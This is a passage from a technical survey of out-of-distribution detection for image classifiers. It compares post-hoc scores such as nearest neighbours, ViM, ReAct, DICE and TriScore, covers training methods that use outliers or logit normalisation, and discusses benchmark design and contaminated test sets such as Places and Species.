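The method may have done poorly on ImageNet because it used many layers. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) reported an average AUROC of 55.5% for it on a ResNet-50, barely better than chance, and attributed this to the large number of classes. Wang, Li and colleagues used only the last hidden layer and got 88.3% on a similar ResNet-50d, better than the seven other existing methods they tried. When they added lower layers on BiT, the AUROC fell from 86.6% to 56%. The two teams used partly different test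 images, but the number of classes was the same, so the layers are the likelier cause.

### Nearest neighbours

The Mahalanobis score describes every class by a mean and a common shape, and real features do not fit that description well. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the features of each class and rejected the Gaussian assumption. Their alternative compares a new image directly with the training images. It scales each feature vector to length one, $z = \Phi(x)/\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert$, stores the scaled vectors of the training set, and finds the distance from the new image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour:

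$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 1000$ for ImageNet. Without scaling the feature vectors to the same length, FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 points worse. Familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors, so the raw distances between them can be large even when the vectors point in much the same direction.

On a CIFAR-10 network, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score. Mahalanobis was better on three of the five unfamiliar datasets, including house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), but its average was worse because it did very badly on two collections of scenes. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score averaged 54.7%, against 58.4% for energy. Its results again varied widely between datasets, with 10.9% on textures but 78.2% on scenes from Places365, where plain MSP had 74.0%.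 Training the network with a contrastive method, which pulls the features of same-class images together, helped much more and lowered the nearest-neighbour average to 38.5%.

Sun, Ming and colleagues also proved that their rule matches an estimate of the best possible detector if unfamiliar images are spread evenly over the regions of feature space where familiar images are rare. The proof therefore does not cover an unfamiliar fox whose features fall among those of familiar dogs.

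### ViM: a residual turned into a logit

ViM (virtual-logit matching) adds one extra class to the logits to represent information they leave out. It shifts the features by a constant so that the logits need no bias term, then finds the $D$ directions that account for most of the variation in the training features. For a network with 2,048 features, Wang, Li and colleagues set $D$ to 1,000. These directions span the main subspace, and the part of a new image's feature vector that lies outside it is the residual, $r(x)$. In the two-feature example, with the first feature as the main subspace, image A has a residual of length 0 and image B has one of length 2.

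The length of the residual becomes the logit of an invented "unfamiliar" class:

$$f_0(x) = \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sum_i \max_k f_k(x_i)}{\sum_i \lVert r(x_i) \rVert}$$

The sums run over a sample of training images, so $\alpha$ gives the new logit the same average size as the largest real one. The softmax then runs over all the logits, and a high probability for the extra class marks the image as unfamiliar. With the sign turned round so that higher means more familiar, this ranks images in the same order as

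$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)} - \alpha \lVert r(x) \rVert$$

which is the energy score minus the scaled residual.

On BiT, ViM, which combines energy and the residual, had an average AUROC of 90.9%, compared with 84.1% for the residual alone and 78.5% for energy alone. It had the highest AUROC on three of the four test sets but came third on the species photographs, which had the shortest residuals. An image has a short residual when it activates the usual features in nearly the usual way, because little of its feature vector then lies outside the main subspace. On a vision transformer trained on far more images, ViM led the Mahalanobis score by only 0.2 points.

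Nearest neighbours and ViM both have difficulty with near-OOD images. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) tested the two methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On textures, they had AUROCs of 97.1% and 98.0%, respectively, far above MSP's 82.4%. On SSB-Hard, whose classes were chosen to resemble ImageNet's, they had 62.6% and 65.5%, below MSP's 72.1%.

### Changing the activations before scoring

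Another group of methods keeps a score such as energy and changes how the network arrives at the logits. ReAct clips large feature values, usually known as activations, at a level $c$:

$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

It then computes the logits from the clipped features. Sun, Guo and Li chose $c$ so that 90% of activations on familiar images fall below it.

In a ResNet-50, average activations on familiar images are about equally strong in every unit, whereas on unfamiliar images a few units respond very strongly. For example, a familiar image might have activations (0.9, 0.8, 1.1, 0.9) and an unfamiliar one (0.2, 0.1, 3.2, 0.2). If every weight is 1, both get a logit of 3.7. Clipping each activation at 1 lowers the familiar image's logit to 3.6 and the unfamiliar one's to 1.5.

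Clipping at the 90th percentile cut the energy score's FPR95 on ImageNet from 58.4% to 31.4%, but clipping at the 65th percentile raised it to 74.6%. Clipping at the 90th percentile also lowered ID accuracy by 1.3 points, though a system can avoid this loss by taking the label from the unclipped network.

*DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) drops weights from the last layer and leaves the activations unchanged. It multiplies each weight by the average activation that the weight receives from training images, which gives the weight's typical contribution to a class. It keeps the weights with the largest contributions and sets the rest to zero. On a CIFAR-10 network, Sun and Li found that familiar images get most of a class's logit from a small share of the units, while unfamiliar images activate many other units erratically. These erratic contributions spread the logits of unfamiliar images over a wide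 range, and some end up as high as those of familiar images. Dropping the weights with small contributions narrows this range and has little effect on familiar images.

DICE lowered the energy score's FPR95 from 68.5% to 49.7% on the CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 58.4% to 34.8% on the ImageNet benchmark. On the ImageNet benchmark, ReAct did better than DICE at detecting species and scene photographs but worse on textures, and combining the two methods lowered FPR95 to 27.3%.

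ASH, proposed by Djurisic and colleagues in 2023, prunes each image's activations by setting the smaller ones to zero. This should help if an unfamiliar image's logit comes from many weak activations and a familiar image's logit comes from a few strong ones. ReAct relies on nearly the opposite pattern. In the four-unit example, pruning the weaker half would leave the familiar image with 2.0 and the unfamiliar one with 3.4, making detection worse. Each explanation may hold for some images and networks, but not for all.

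### TriScore and deliberately altered images

TriScore, which Gursoy and Mansard published in October 2026, combines three signals from one trained classifier, each of which measures how unusual the image is.

- **Energy.** The method subtracts the average logit of each class from that class's logit before computing the energy, so that classes with habitually high logits do not distort it.
- **Closeness to another label.** It takes the margin between the top logit and the mean of the next four, and divides it by how steeply that margin changes as the last features change. A margin of 4 with a slope of 2 would vanish after a move of about 2 units, but with a slope of 8 it would take only half a unit.
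- **Consistency.** It compares the class probabilities for the original picture with those for a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped one.

The method standardises each signal on at most 5,000 familiar images, giving a value $z_j$ in standard deviations, and combines them as

$$S_{\text{Tri}}(x) = -\sum_j w_j z_j, \qquad w_j \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\max(0,\, z_j - \kappa_j)}{0.6}\right)$$

where $\kappa_j$ marks the upper end of the usual range for signal $j$. If one signal stands 2.5 above its limit and the others are within theirs, it gets 97% of the weight. A plain average would let two normal readings drown out the abnormal one.

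The paper compares TriScore with 15 existing post-hoc methods on four ImageNet networks: the convolutional ResNet-50 and RegNet, and the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. It tests them on ordinary OOD images and on familiar photographs with small changes designed to make the classifier give the wrong label. Each cell below gives the average AUROC for ordinary OOD images, then for altered photographs.

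| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 82.7 / 54.6 | 92.1 / 70.3 | 70.7 / 59.6 | 77.3 / 59.4 |
| GEN | 83.3 / 55.5 | 92.8 / 70.2 | 83.8 / 62.0 | 85.0 / 65.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.6 / 58.0 | 90.3 / 58.9 | 82.5 / 55.0 | 80.5 / 59.2 |
| ViM | 82.4 / 56.6 | 90.2 / 59.8 | 84.9 / 55.2 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
| ReAct | 85.5 / 56.2 | 83.6 / 62.6 | 77.5 / 58.4 | 81.9 / 61.8 |
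| DICE | 82.0 / 53.0 | 81.2 / 61.1 | 73.8 / 59.4 | 54.5 / 65.2 |
| ASH | 87.0 / 55.7 | 76.4 / 52.2 | 52.4 / 51.1 | 45.6 / 52.1 |
| TriScore | 80.0 / 62.1 | 89.3 / 72.0 | 80.0 / 63.1 | 81.4 / 65.9 |

The performance of activation shaping on ordinary OOD images depends heavily on the network. ASH is the best method in the table on ResNet-50 but worse than chance on Swin-T. ReAct improves on the energy score for three networks but loses more than eight points on RegNet.

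Detection that relies on one signal can fail on altered images. Suppose an alteration changes the logits for dog, cat and horse from (9, 2, 1) to (2, 9, 1). The predicted label is now wrong, but MSP, maximum logit, energy, GEN and LogitGap keep the same values because none of them depends on which class has which logit. Real alterations don't swap logits this neatly, and how well each score performs on them varies by network. For example, energy reaches 70.3% on RegNet and 54.6% on ResNet-50.

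TriScore has the highest average AUROC on altured images for all four networks, and its lowest result, 62.1%, is higher than any rival's lowest. Its detection is still poor. At the threshold Gursoy and Mansard set to catch 95% of the altered images, TriScore wrongly flags between 71% and 89% of ordinary photographs. (They call this figure FPR@95, but it is not the FPR95 used elsewhere.) The alterations targeted only the classifier, and they concede that TriScore does not withstand alterations that target the detector. On ordinary OOD images it averages 82.7%, behind seven of the 15 existing methods.

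The evidence for combining signals is stronger than the evidence for choosing the three that TriScore uses. When Gursoy and Mansard merged the rankings of GEN, nearest neighbours and MSP, the average AUROC on altered images was 66.8%, one point above TriScore's. The paper gives two figures for the closeness signal alone, 59.5% in one comparison and 63.2% in another, so it is hard to say how much the combination improves on its best signal.

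### Storage, computing time and access

The storage figures are for ImageNet, with a 2,048-feature network unless a range is given. Gursoy and Mansard measured the times, which include any setup, in a CIFAR-10 run on one graphics processor.

| Method | What it stores | What it reads from the network | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | nothing | probabilities | 25.6 |
| Energy | nothing | logits | 26.9 |
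| ASH | nothing | last hidden layer | 40.5 |
| ReAct | one clipping level | last hidden layer | 37.8 |
| DICE | about 2 million on/off entries | last hidden layer and its weights | 23.5 |
| ViM | about 2.1 million numbers | last hidden layer and logits | 46.1 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | about 6.2 million numbers | last hidden layer | not timed |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.28 million feature vectors (3.9 to 15.5 GB) | last hidden layer | 380.4 |
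| TriScore | one mean logit per class, a few constants | logits, late features and gradients | 65.4 |

The run times reflect the code as much as the methods. GEN needs only the probabilities, yet it took 84.8 seconds in the same run, longer than TriScore, which makes three passes through the network and three partial passes back. Nearest neighbours took about 15 times as long as MSP here, but Sun, Ming and colleagues used a fast search library on ImageNet and measured 10.3 milliseconds per image, against 7.0 for MSP. They also found that using a random 1% of the training images, with $k$ reduced to 10, detected just as well (an FPR95 of 54.3%) and took no measurable extra time. Storage is therefore a much smaller obstacle than the 15.5 GB suggests.

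Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours, ViM and DICE all need a pass over the training images, so someone who has downloaded a trained network without its data cannot use these methods. ReAct and TriScore need only a sample of familiar images.

Stored statistics also go out of date when the network changes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on networks that learned CIFAR-100 in stages of a few classes each. MSP, maximum logit, energy and entropy were the most reliable. The Mahalanobis score did much worse under almost every training method. The team updated its means and covariance after each stage but did not recompute those of earlier classes. Anyone comparing two ways of training a classifier has to rebuild the means, masks or feature bank for each network, or the comparison will partly measure how outdated they are.

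## Training classifiers to be less confident on outliers

All the detectors described so far use a classifier already trained on familiar images alone. Other methods change the training. Some train the network on real unfamiliar images as well, some generate substitutes for them, and some change only the loss on familiar images. Unlike scoring a fixed network, retraining can make the classifier worse at its original task, so ID accuracy matters here as much as detection.

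### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, gave the classifier a second set of training pictures, the outliers, that are meant to lie outside the known classes. The outliers have no labels. Instead, the loss rewards the network for spreading its probability evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k(x')\Big]$$

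The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on familiar images. The second is smallest when every class gets probability $1/K$. This term's weight is $\lambda$, which was 0.5 in the image experiments.

Suppose the fox picture that got 86.7% dog, 11.7% cat and 1.6% horse is one of the outliers. The second term of its loss is 2.14, and the minimum for three classes is 1.10. Each training step changes a logit in proportion to the difference between that class's probability and one third, so the dog logit falls while the cat and horse logits rise. The method relies on the classifier also becoming less confident on unfamiliar pictures that are not in the outlier set.

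The team fine-tuned networks that were already trained, usually for ten more passes through the data. For CIFAR networks, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a web collection, with the images that also appear in CIFAR removed. MSP's average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100, while the CIFAR-10 error rate rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training from scratch with outliers takes longer, but it improved detection further and lowered the error rate to 4.26%. The paper's FPR95 figures are not comparable with those used here because they swap the roles of ID and OOD images.

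### Energy fine-tuning

The outlier term above equals the energy score minus the average logit. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither this term nor the cross-entropy, so the two losses leave the overall level of the logits unconstrained, even though the energy score depends on it.

Liu and colleagues trained the level directly. Written with the energy score $S$, which is high for familiar images, their loss is

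$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\, a - S(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\, S(x') - b)^2\big]\Big)$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$ and, for CIFAR-10, $a = 23$ and $b = 5$. A familiar image pays a penalty if its score is below 23, and an outlier pays one if its score is above 5. A familiar photograph with a score of 11.19 would incur a penalty of 139.5, and an outlier with a score of 7.11 a penalty of 4.5. Once both are past their margins, the penalty vanishes and only cross-entropy remains.

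*Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) later compared the same two fine-tuning methods using a different outlier set, Tiny ImageNet. Each cell gives the average FPR95, then ID accuracy, both in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Zhu and colleagues |
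|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no fine-tuning | 51.0 / 94.8 | 52.2 / 94.8 | 80.4 / 76.0 | 79.7 / 76.0 |
| Energy, no fine-tuning | 33.0 / 94.8 | 32.8 / 94.8 | 73.6 / 76.0 | 71.9 / 76.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 8.5 / 94.7 | 13.8 / 94.5 | 58.1 / 75.7 | 27.7 / 75.4 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 3.3 / 95.1 | 18.2 / 94.5 | 47.6 / 75.4 | 27.9 / 75.0 |

In every column, fine-tuning with real outliers improves detection by more than switching from MSP to energy does, and it lowers accuracy by less than one point. But on Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, the Mahalanobis score reached an FPR95 of 54.0% without fine-tuning, better than outlier exposure's 58.1%. It is unclear which of the two fine-tuning losses is better. Energy fine-tuning did better in both of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, but they fine-tuned each network only once, and more than half of its lead on CIFAR-100 came from a single test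 set, the house numbers. Zhu and colleagues left out house numbers and found that outlier exposure did better on CIFAR-10 and that the two losses were level on CIFAR-100.

### Must the outliers resemble what turns up later?

The main objection to outlier exposure is that the outliers chosen for training may not resemble the unfamiliar images the classifier later receives. Zhu and colleagues add that the most useful outliers, those close to the border with the familiar classes, are the hardest to gather.

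Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the outliers need to be varied and realistic but don't have to resemble the test images. For example, fine-tuning a network that reads house numbers with everyday photographs as outliers raised its AUROC on icons and emojis from 96.4% to 99.8%. They also gave a CIFAR-10 network outliers from a growing number of CIFAR-100's classes and measured AUPR, a ranking metric that accounts for how rare OOD images are. AUPR was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. The number of images mattered less, and cutting the web collection to 50,000 pictures barely hurt detection.

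Some outliers were of very little use for training. When the outliers were images with added noise, the network learned to recognise the noise but got no better at detecting other kinds of outliers. Using images from CIFAR-10's ten classes as outliers hardly helped a network trained to classify CIFAR-100.

The two studies in the table provide further evidence that the choice of outliers matters. They share five test sets, and on these MSP had an FPR95 of about 80% in both studies for CIFAR-100 classifiers before fine-tuning. After outlier exposure, it was 57% for Liu and colleagues, who used the web collection, and 28% for Zhu and colleagues, who used Tiny ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, the web collection did better, with 9% against 14%. The fine-tuning may have differed in other ways, but the outliers are the most obvious explanation.

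Outlier exposure is weakest on near-OOD images. It raised a CIFAR-100 network's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images from 75.4% to only 75.7%. A network trained on Places365 improved from 61.5% to 63.1% on 69 other types of scene, although its average over all test sets rose from 66.5% to 90.6%. Poor coverage in the outlier set may not fully explain these small gains, since a broad web collection very probably contains cats and lorries like those in CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 network improved more on CIFAR-100 images, from 87.9% to 93.3%. That test may have been easier than it looks, because the researchers removed the CIFAR images from the outliers but did not report removing other images of the same classes.

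Zhu and colleagues' remedy, DivOE, alters some of the outliers in each batch by changing their pixels in small steps that increase the outlier loss. These changes make the network more confident about the outliers, and DivOE then trains it on the altered versions as well. This lowered FPR95 from 13.8% to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.7% to 24.8% on CIFAR-100. The gains are consistent but small compared with the difference that the original choice of outliers seems to make.

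### Outliers made from familiar images

If suitable outliers are hard to find, researchers can try to generate them. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an early version of this idea, in which a second network generates images near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, this approach raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, while fine-tuning with real outliers raised it to 97.2%.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, avoided generating pictures and sampled feature vectors instead. VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, repeats these steps during training:

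1. It computes the mean of each class's features and a shared covariance matrix, as the Mahalanobis score does.
2. It draws random points from the Gaussian cloud these describe for each class and keeps only the very unlikely ones, at the cloud's edge.
3. It passes those points through the last layer to get logits and an energy value.
4. A small learned function converts the energy into $q$, the probability that the input is familiar.

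With $v$ for a virtual outlier, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log q(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[-\log(1 - q(v))\big]\Big)$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss. After training, $q$ serves as the detection score.

VOS worked well for object detectors. In a detector trained on driving scenes, it cut FPR95 from 60.1% with the plain energy score to 44.3% when the unfamiliar objects came from COCO, and the detector remained as accurate. Zhu and colleagues found almost no benefit for image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, VOS had an FPR95 of 34.3%, slightly worse than the 32.8% of the energy score without retraining. On CIFAR-100, VOS had 70.9% and the energy score 71.9%. VOS also assumes that features follow Gaussian distributions. Sun, Ming and colleagues rejected this assumption with a statistical test.

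Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, aimed at near-OOD images, which they expect to fall between the familiar classes. They first train the classifier until it approaches neural collapse, a state late in training in which the features of each class gather tightly around their mean and all the class means lie about equally far from a common centre. The method then blends the features of two images from different classes:

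$$h_{\text{mix}} = u\,h_i + (1-u)\,h_j, \qquad 0 < u < 1$$

A blend lies closer to the centre than the class means do. With ten classes, a half-and-half mix of two class means lies at two thirds of their distance. BootOOD turns this into a training signal by scaling each blend to length one, giving $\tilde h$, and adding three terms to cross-entropy:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1\, \text{CE}\big(g(\tilde h), s\big) + \lambda_2 \big(\lVert \tilde h - \mu \rVert - \rho_s\big)^2 + \lambda_3\, \text{mean}_c\, |\cos(\tilde h, w_c)|$$

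Here $\mu$ is the centre and $\rho_s$ is one of several target distances, all shorter than the typical distance of familiar images. An extra output, $g$, predicts which target applies, and the last term pushes blends away from the directions of the class weights $w_c$. The printed algorithm picks the target at random for each blend, so it is unclear what the network can learn from the prediction term, but removing that term lowered AUROC by about 0.9% on CIFAR-100. After training, the method discards the extra output and uses an ordinary detection score.

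BootOOD reached a near-OOD AUROC of 92.4% on CIFAR-10, against 90.7% for nearest neighbours on the standard network, and 83.1% on CIFAR-100, against 81.6% for maximum logit. ID accuracy fell from 95.2% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 77.2% to 78.9% on CIFAR-100. These are good results for a method that uses no real outliers, but they depend on using a different score for each dataset. The 92.4% on CIFAR-10 came from the length of the feature vector, while MSP reached 89.2%. On CIFAR-100, this length score reached only 43.1%, worse than chance, although the training is supposed to give unfamiliar images shorter features. Wang and colleagues say they chose each score using only familiar validation images, but those images cannot show which score best separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

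### Logit normalisation

Logit normalisation (LogitNorm), proposed by Wei and colleagues in 2022, needs no outliers. It removes an incentive for overconfidence from the loss on familiar images. Once a network classifies an image correctly, it can reduce cross-entropy further by scaling up all its logits. For an image of a dog with logits (9, 7, 5), where the first is for dog, the loss is 0.143. Doubling the logits to (18, 14, 10) cuts the loss to 0.018 without changing the predicted class.

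LogitNorm holds the length of the logit vector constant during training. It divides the logits by their length $\lVert f(x) \rVert$ and by a fixed temperature $\tau$ before the softmax:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)/(\tau \lVert f(x) \rVert)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)/(\tau \lVert f(x) \rVert)}}$$

With LogitNorm, doubling every logit doesn't change the loss, so the network can lower the loss only by changing the logits' proportions. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, LogitNorm had a near-OOD AUROC of 82.4%, compared with 84.2% for BootOOD. LogitNorm's ID accuracy was 86.5%, about the same as the standard network's 86.4%.

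### Two comparisons from 2026

Plain cross-entropy is harder to beat than the number of alternatives suggests. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, a study from March, trained a ResNet-18 five times with each of four losses, none of which uses outliers:

- Cross-entropy, scored by the entropy of the probabilities.
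- Prototype loss, which pulls each image's features towards a learned point for its class. Its score was entropy on CIFAR-10 and MSP on the other two datasets.
- Triplet loss, which makes an image's features closer to those of a same-class image than to those of an image from another class. Its score was the distance to the nearest training image.
- Average-precision loss, which ranks images of a class above all others on that class's output. Its score was entropy.

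Each cell gives ID accuracy, near-OOD AUROC and far-OOD AUROC, in percent.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.0 / 88.2 / 91.0 | 77.1 / 80.9 / 80.5 | 86.7 / 83.5 / 91.2 |
| Prototype | 95.1 / 87.9 / 91.3 | 78.2 / 80.0 / 79.9 | 86.1 / 80.8 / 89.7 |
| Triplet | 93.6 / 88.9 / 92.3 | 69.0 / 77.0 / 80.5 | 68.1 / 74.4 / 84.7 |
| Average precision | 94.9 / 88.8 / 92.3 | 77.2 / 79.3 / 77.7 | 86.7 / 82.5 / 90.5 |

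Triplet and average-precision loss detected OOD images slightly better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. On datasets with more classes, cross-entropy was best or nearly tied for best on both kinds of OOD image, while triplet loss reduced accuracy by eight points on CIFAR-100 and by more than 18 on ImageNet-200. The study used different detection scores for different losses, so its results compare pairs of loss and score, and a different score could change the ranking. It does not report FPR95.

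Cross-entropy training's near-OOD AUROC of 83.5% on ImageNet-200 is higher than the 82.4% of LogitNorm, a newer method, and only 0.6 points below that of BootOOD, also newer. All three results use the same network design and near-OOD test sets, but they come from separate studies, so the small differences may not be meaningful. BootOOD's lead over cross-entropy is larger on CIFAR-10 (4.2 points) and CIFAR-100 (2.1 points).

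In April 2026, Ray and Srivastava examined auxiliary losses, which are extra terms added to cross-entropy to shape the features. They removed these terms one at a time from their classifier, VOLTA, and measured how well it distinguished CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The full version had an AUROC of 83.3%, compared with 82.6% without the loss for reconstructing class prototypes and 83.6% without the loss that keeps the prototypes apart. Removing either the contrastive loss or the loss that widens the margin between the top two classes made no measurable difference. ID accuracy stayed between 86.1% and 86.4% throughout.

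This is weaker evidence against auxiliary losses than it may seem. The study used three random seeds and one pair of datasets. VOLTA also trains only a small network on top of fixed ResNet-18 features, so the extra losses could not alter most of the features. Because the study removed one loss at a time, the others may have made up for the missing one. The paper's main results are for a version without any of the four losses, which had an AUROC of only 80.2%. The cause of the drop is unclear because the paper describes the full model with these losses in one place and without them in another.

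Training with outliers, which neither comparison tested, has still produced the largest gains, but mostly on far-OOD images, and it requires a suitable outlier set. Among the methods that need no outliers, BootOOD comes closest to improving near-OOD detection without reducing accuracy, but only if the operator knows in advance which score to use. There is still a need for a training method that uses only ID images, improves detection with a score chosen in advance, and preserves ID accuracy.

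## How detection benchmarks developed

Detection results depend heavily on which unfamiliar images researchers use for testing. Until about 2022 most teams chose their own, so readers could rarely compare figures across papers. Shared benchmarks have since fixed much of this, but audits of the shared test sets have found faults serious enough to change which detector looks best.

### One dataset against another

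The first tests reused existing datasets. Hendrycks and Gimpel, for example, paired CIFAR-10 with photographs of scenes. Another common pairing was CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from street-view photographs. Pairing whole datasets takes little work, and their classes usually differ. But the cameras, cropping, colours and resolution usually differ too, and a detector can respond to any of these differences.

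An early objection, raised by Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, was that the outliers used to fit a detector may differ from those it encounters in use. They proposed a test with three datasets: a familiar one, an unfamiliar one for fitting the detector, and a different unfamiliar one for testing it. Most researchers did not change their practice. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) charted the test sets of more than 100 papers from leading conferences in *OpenOOD v1.5* and found no consistent pattern.

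### OpenOOD

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) built *OpenOOD* to compare competing methods under the same conditions. They complained that some papers reported only the datasets on which their method did well, that some tests were saturated, with scores above 99%, and that teams prepared the same images differently. *OpenOOD* combined 35 methods and nine benchmarks, four of them for OOD detection, in a single code base. It separated near-OOD sets, which differ from the training data only in class, from far-OOD sets, which also differ plainly in style. The team also removed overlapping images, including 1,207 Tiny ImageNet pictures that showed CIFAR-10 classes.

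The first version reported only one training run per method. The outliers it supplied for training also shared classes with the test sets, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification for any method that used them. Version 1.5 uses separate outlier classes for training, tuning and testing, and it trains each network three times except on the full ImageNet.

The table shows the three tests that matter most for comparing training methods. Denipitiyage and colleagues still used all three in November 2026.

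| Familiar classes | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Unfamiliar images for tuning | Outliers for training (optional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 images from 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes | 597 other ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 images from 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes | 597 other ImageNet classes |
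| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 other OpenImage-O images | the other 800 ImageNet classes |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, Textures contains patterns such as stripes, and the iNaturalist images used here are photographs of plants. SSB-hard has 49,000 pictures from 980 categories of a larger version of ImageNet. The standard network is a ResNet-18 trained for 100 passes through the data. Each detector's settings come from a search on the tuning images. The main results are ID accuracy, average AUROC over the near-OOD sets, and average AUROC over the far-OOD sets.

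For CIFAR, the near-OOD and far-OOD groups are based on what the images show. ImageNet's classes were too varied for Zhang and colleagues to sort the datasets this way, so they grouped them by how well detectors performed on them. Near-OOD images are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet by definition.

FPR95 also depends on which images count as positives. The 2022 version uses ID images, so its FPR95 has the usual meaning, the share of OOD images accepted. Version 1.5 uses OOD images, so its FPR95 is the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. AUROC is the same either way. In the example with 20 familiar images and five unfamiliar ones, both versions give 60%. If the fox scores above every familiar image, the usual FPR95 stays at 60% but the other rises to 100%, because catching the fox then means flagging every familiar image. The switch may explain why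 Denipitiyage and colleagues took the 30% for the share of familiar images wrongly flagged, since version 1.5 measures that share.

When methods were tested under the same conditions, several well-known gains shrank or disappeared. ODIN far outperformed MSP on CIFAR-10 in its original paper, but in OpenOOD version 1.5 its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 82.9%, below MSP's 88.0%. The network, test sets and tuning had all changed, so tuning alone may not explain the reversal. In the near-OOD tests, LogitNorm beat MSP by more than four points on CIFAR-10 but trailed it by 1.4 points on the full ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no single method performs best across the benchmarks.

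### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar sets

A test set for out-of-distribution detection is only useful if its images are unfamiliar to the classifier. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the sets most often used with ImageNet. They counted an image as ID if it showed any object from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even in the background.

In Places, a set of scene photographs, 59.5% of the images were in-distribution (ID), as were 57.0% of those in Species, a set of images of animals, plants and fungi. Some overlaps came from the class lists. For example, Places includes hayfields, and ImageNet has a class for hay. Others occurred by chance in individual pictures, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures.

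If a detector accepts the zebra picture, it is right, but the benchmark counts an error. Let $c$ be the share of ID images in the test set, $a$ the share of those that the detector accepts, and $f$ its true FPR95 on the rest. Then

$$\text{measured FPR95} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

A perfect detector would have $f = 0$ and, at the usual threshold, $a = 95\%$. On Places it would score about 57%.

Real detectors score better than that, which is worrying. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested EVA02-L, a large transformer, with 21 post-hoc detectors. The best had an FPR95 of 25.3% on Places. It can only have reached that score by rejecting many pictures that do show ImageNet objects, and recognising more of them would make its score worse.

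Bitterwolf and colleagues found cases where a stronger network scored worse for this reason. One picture shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, and the benchmark penalised its confidence. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for rejecting the image.

The definition is strict, and some operators would rather have the flying fox flagged even if there are oranges in the image. But that objection does not apply to the hayfields, or to an animal whose species belongs to an ImageNet class.

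Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how cleaning changed results on 11 older test sets, using the samples from which Bitterwolf and colleagues had removed every ID image. The average of EVA02-L's best FPR95 on each set fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. The table gives six of the 11 sets.

| Test set | ID images in the audit | Best FPR95, full set | Best FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
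| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |

The cleaned samples are small (153 images for Places), and the best detector sometimes changed after cleaning, but the results shifted in the same direction on all 11 sets.

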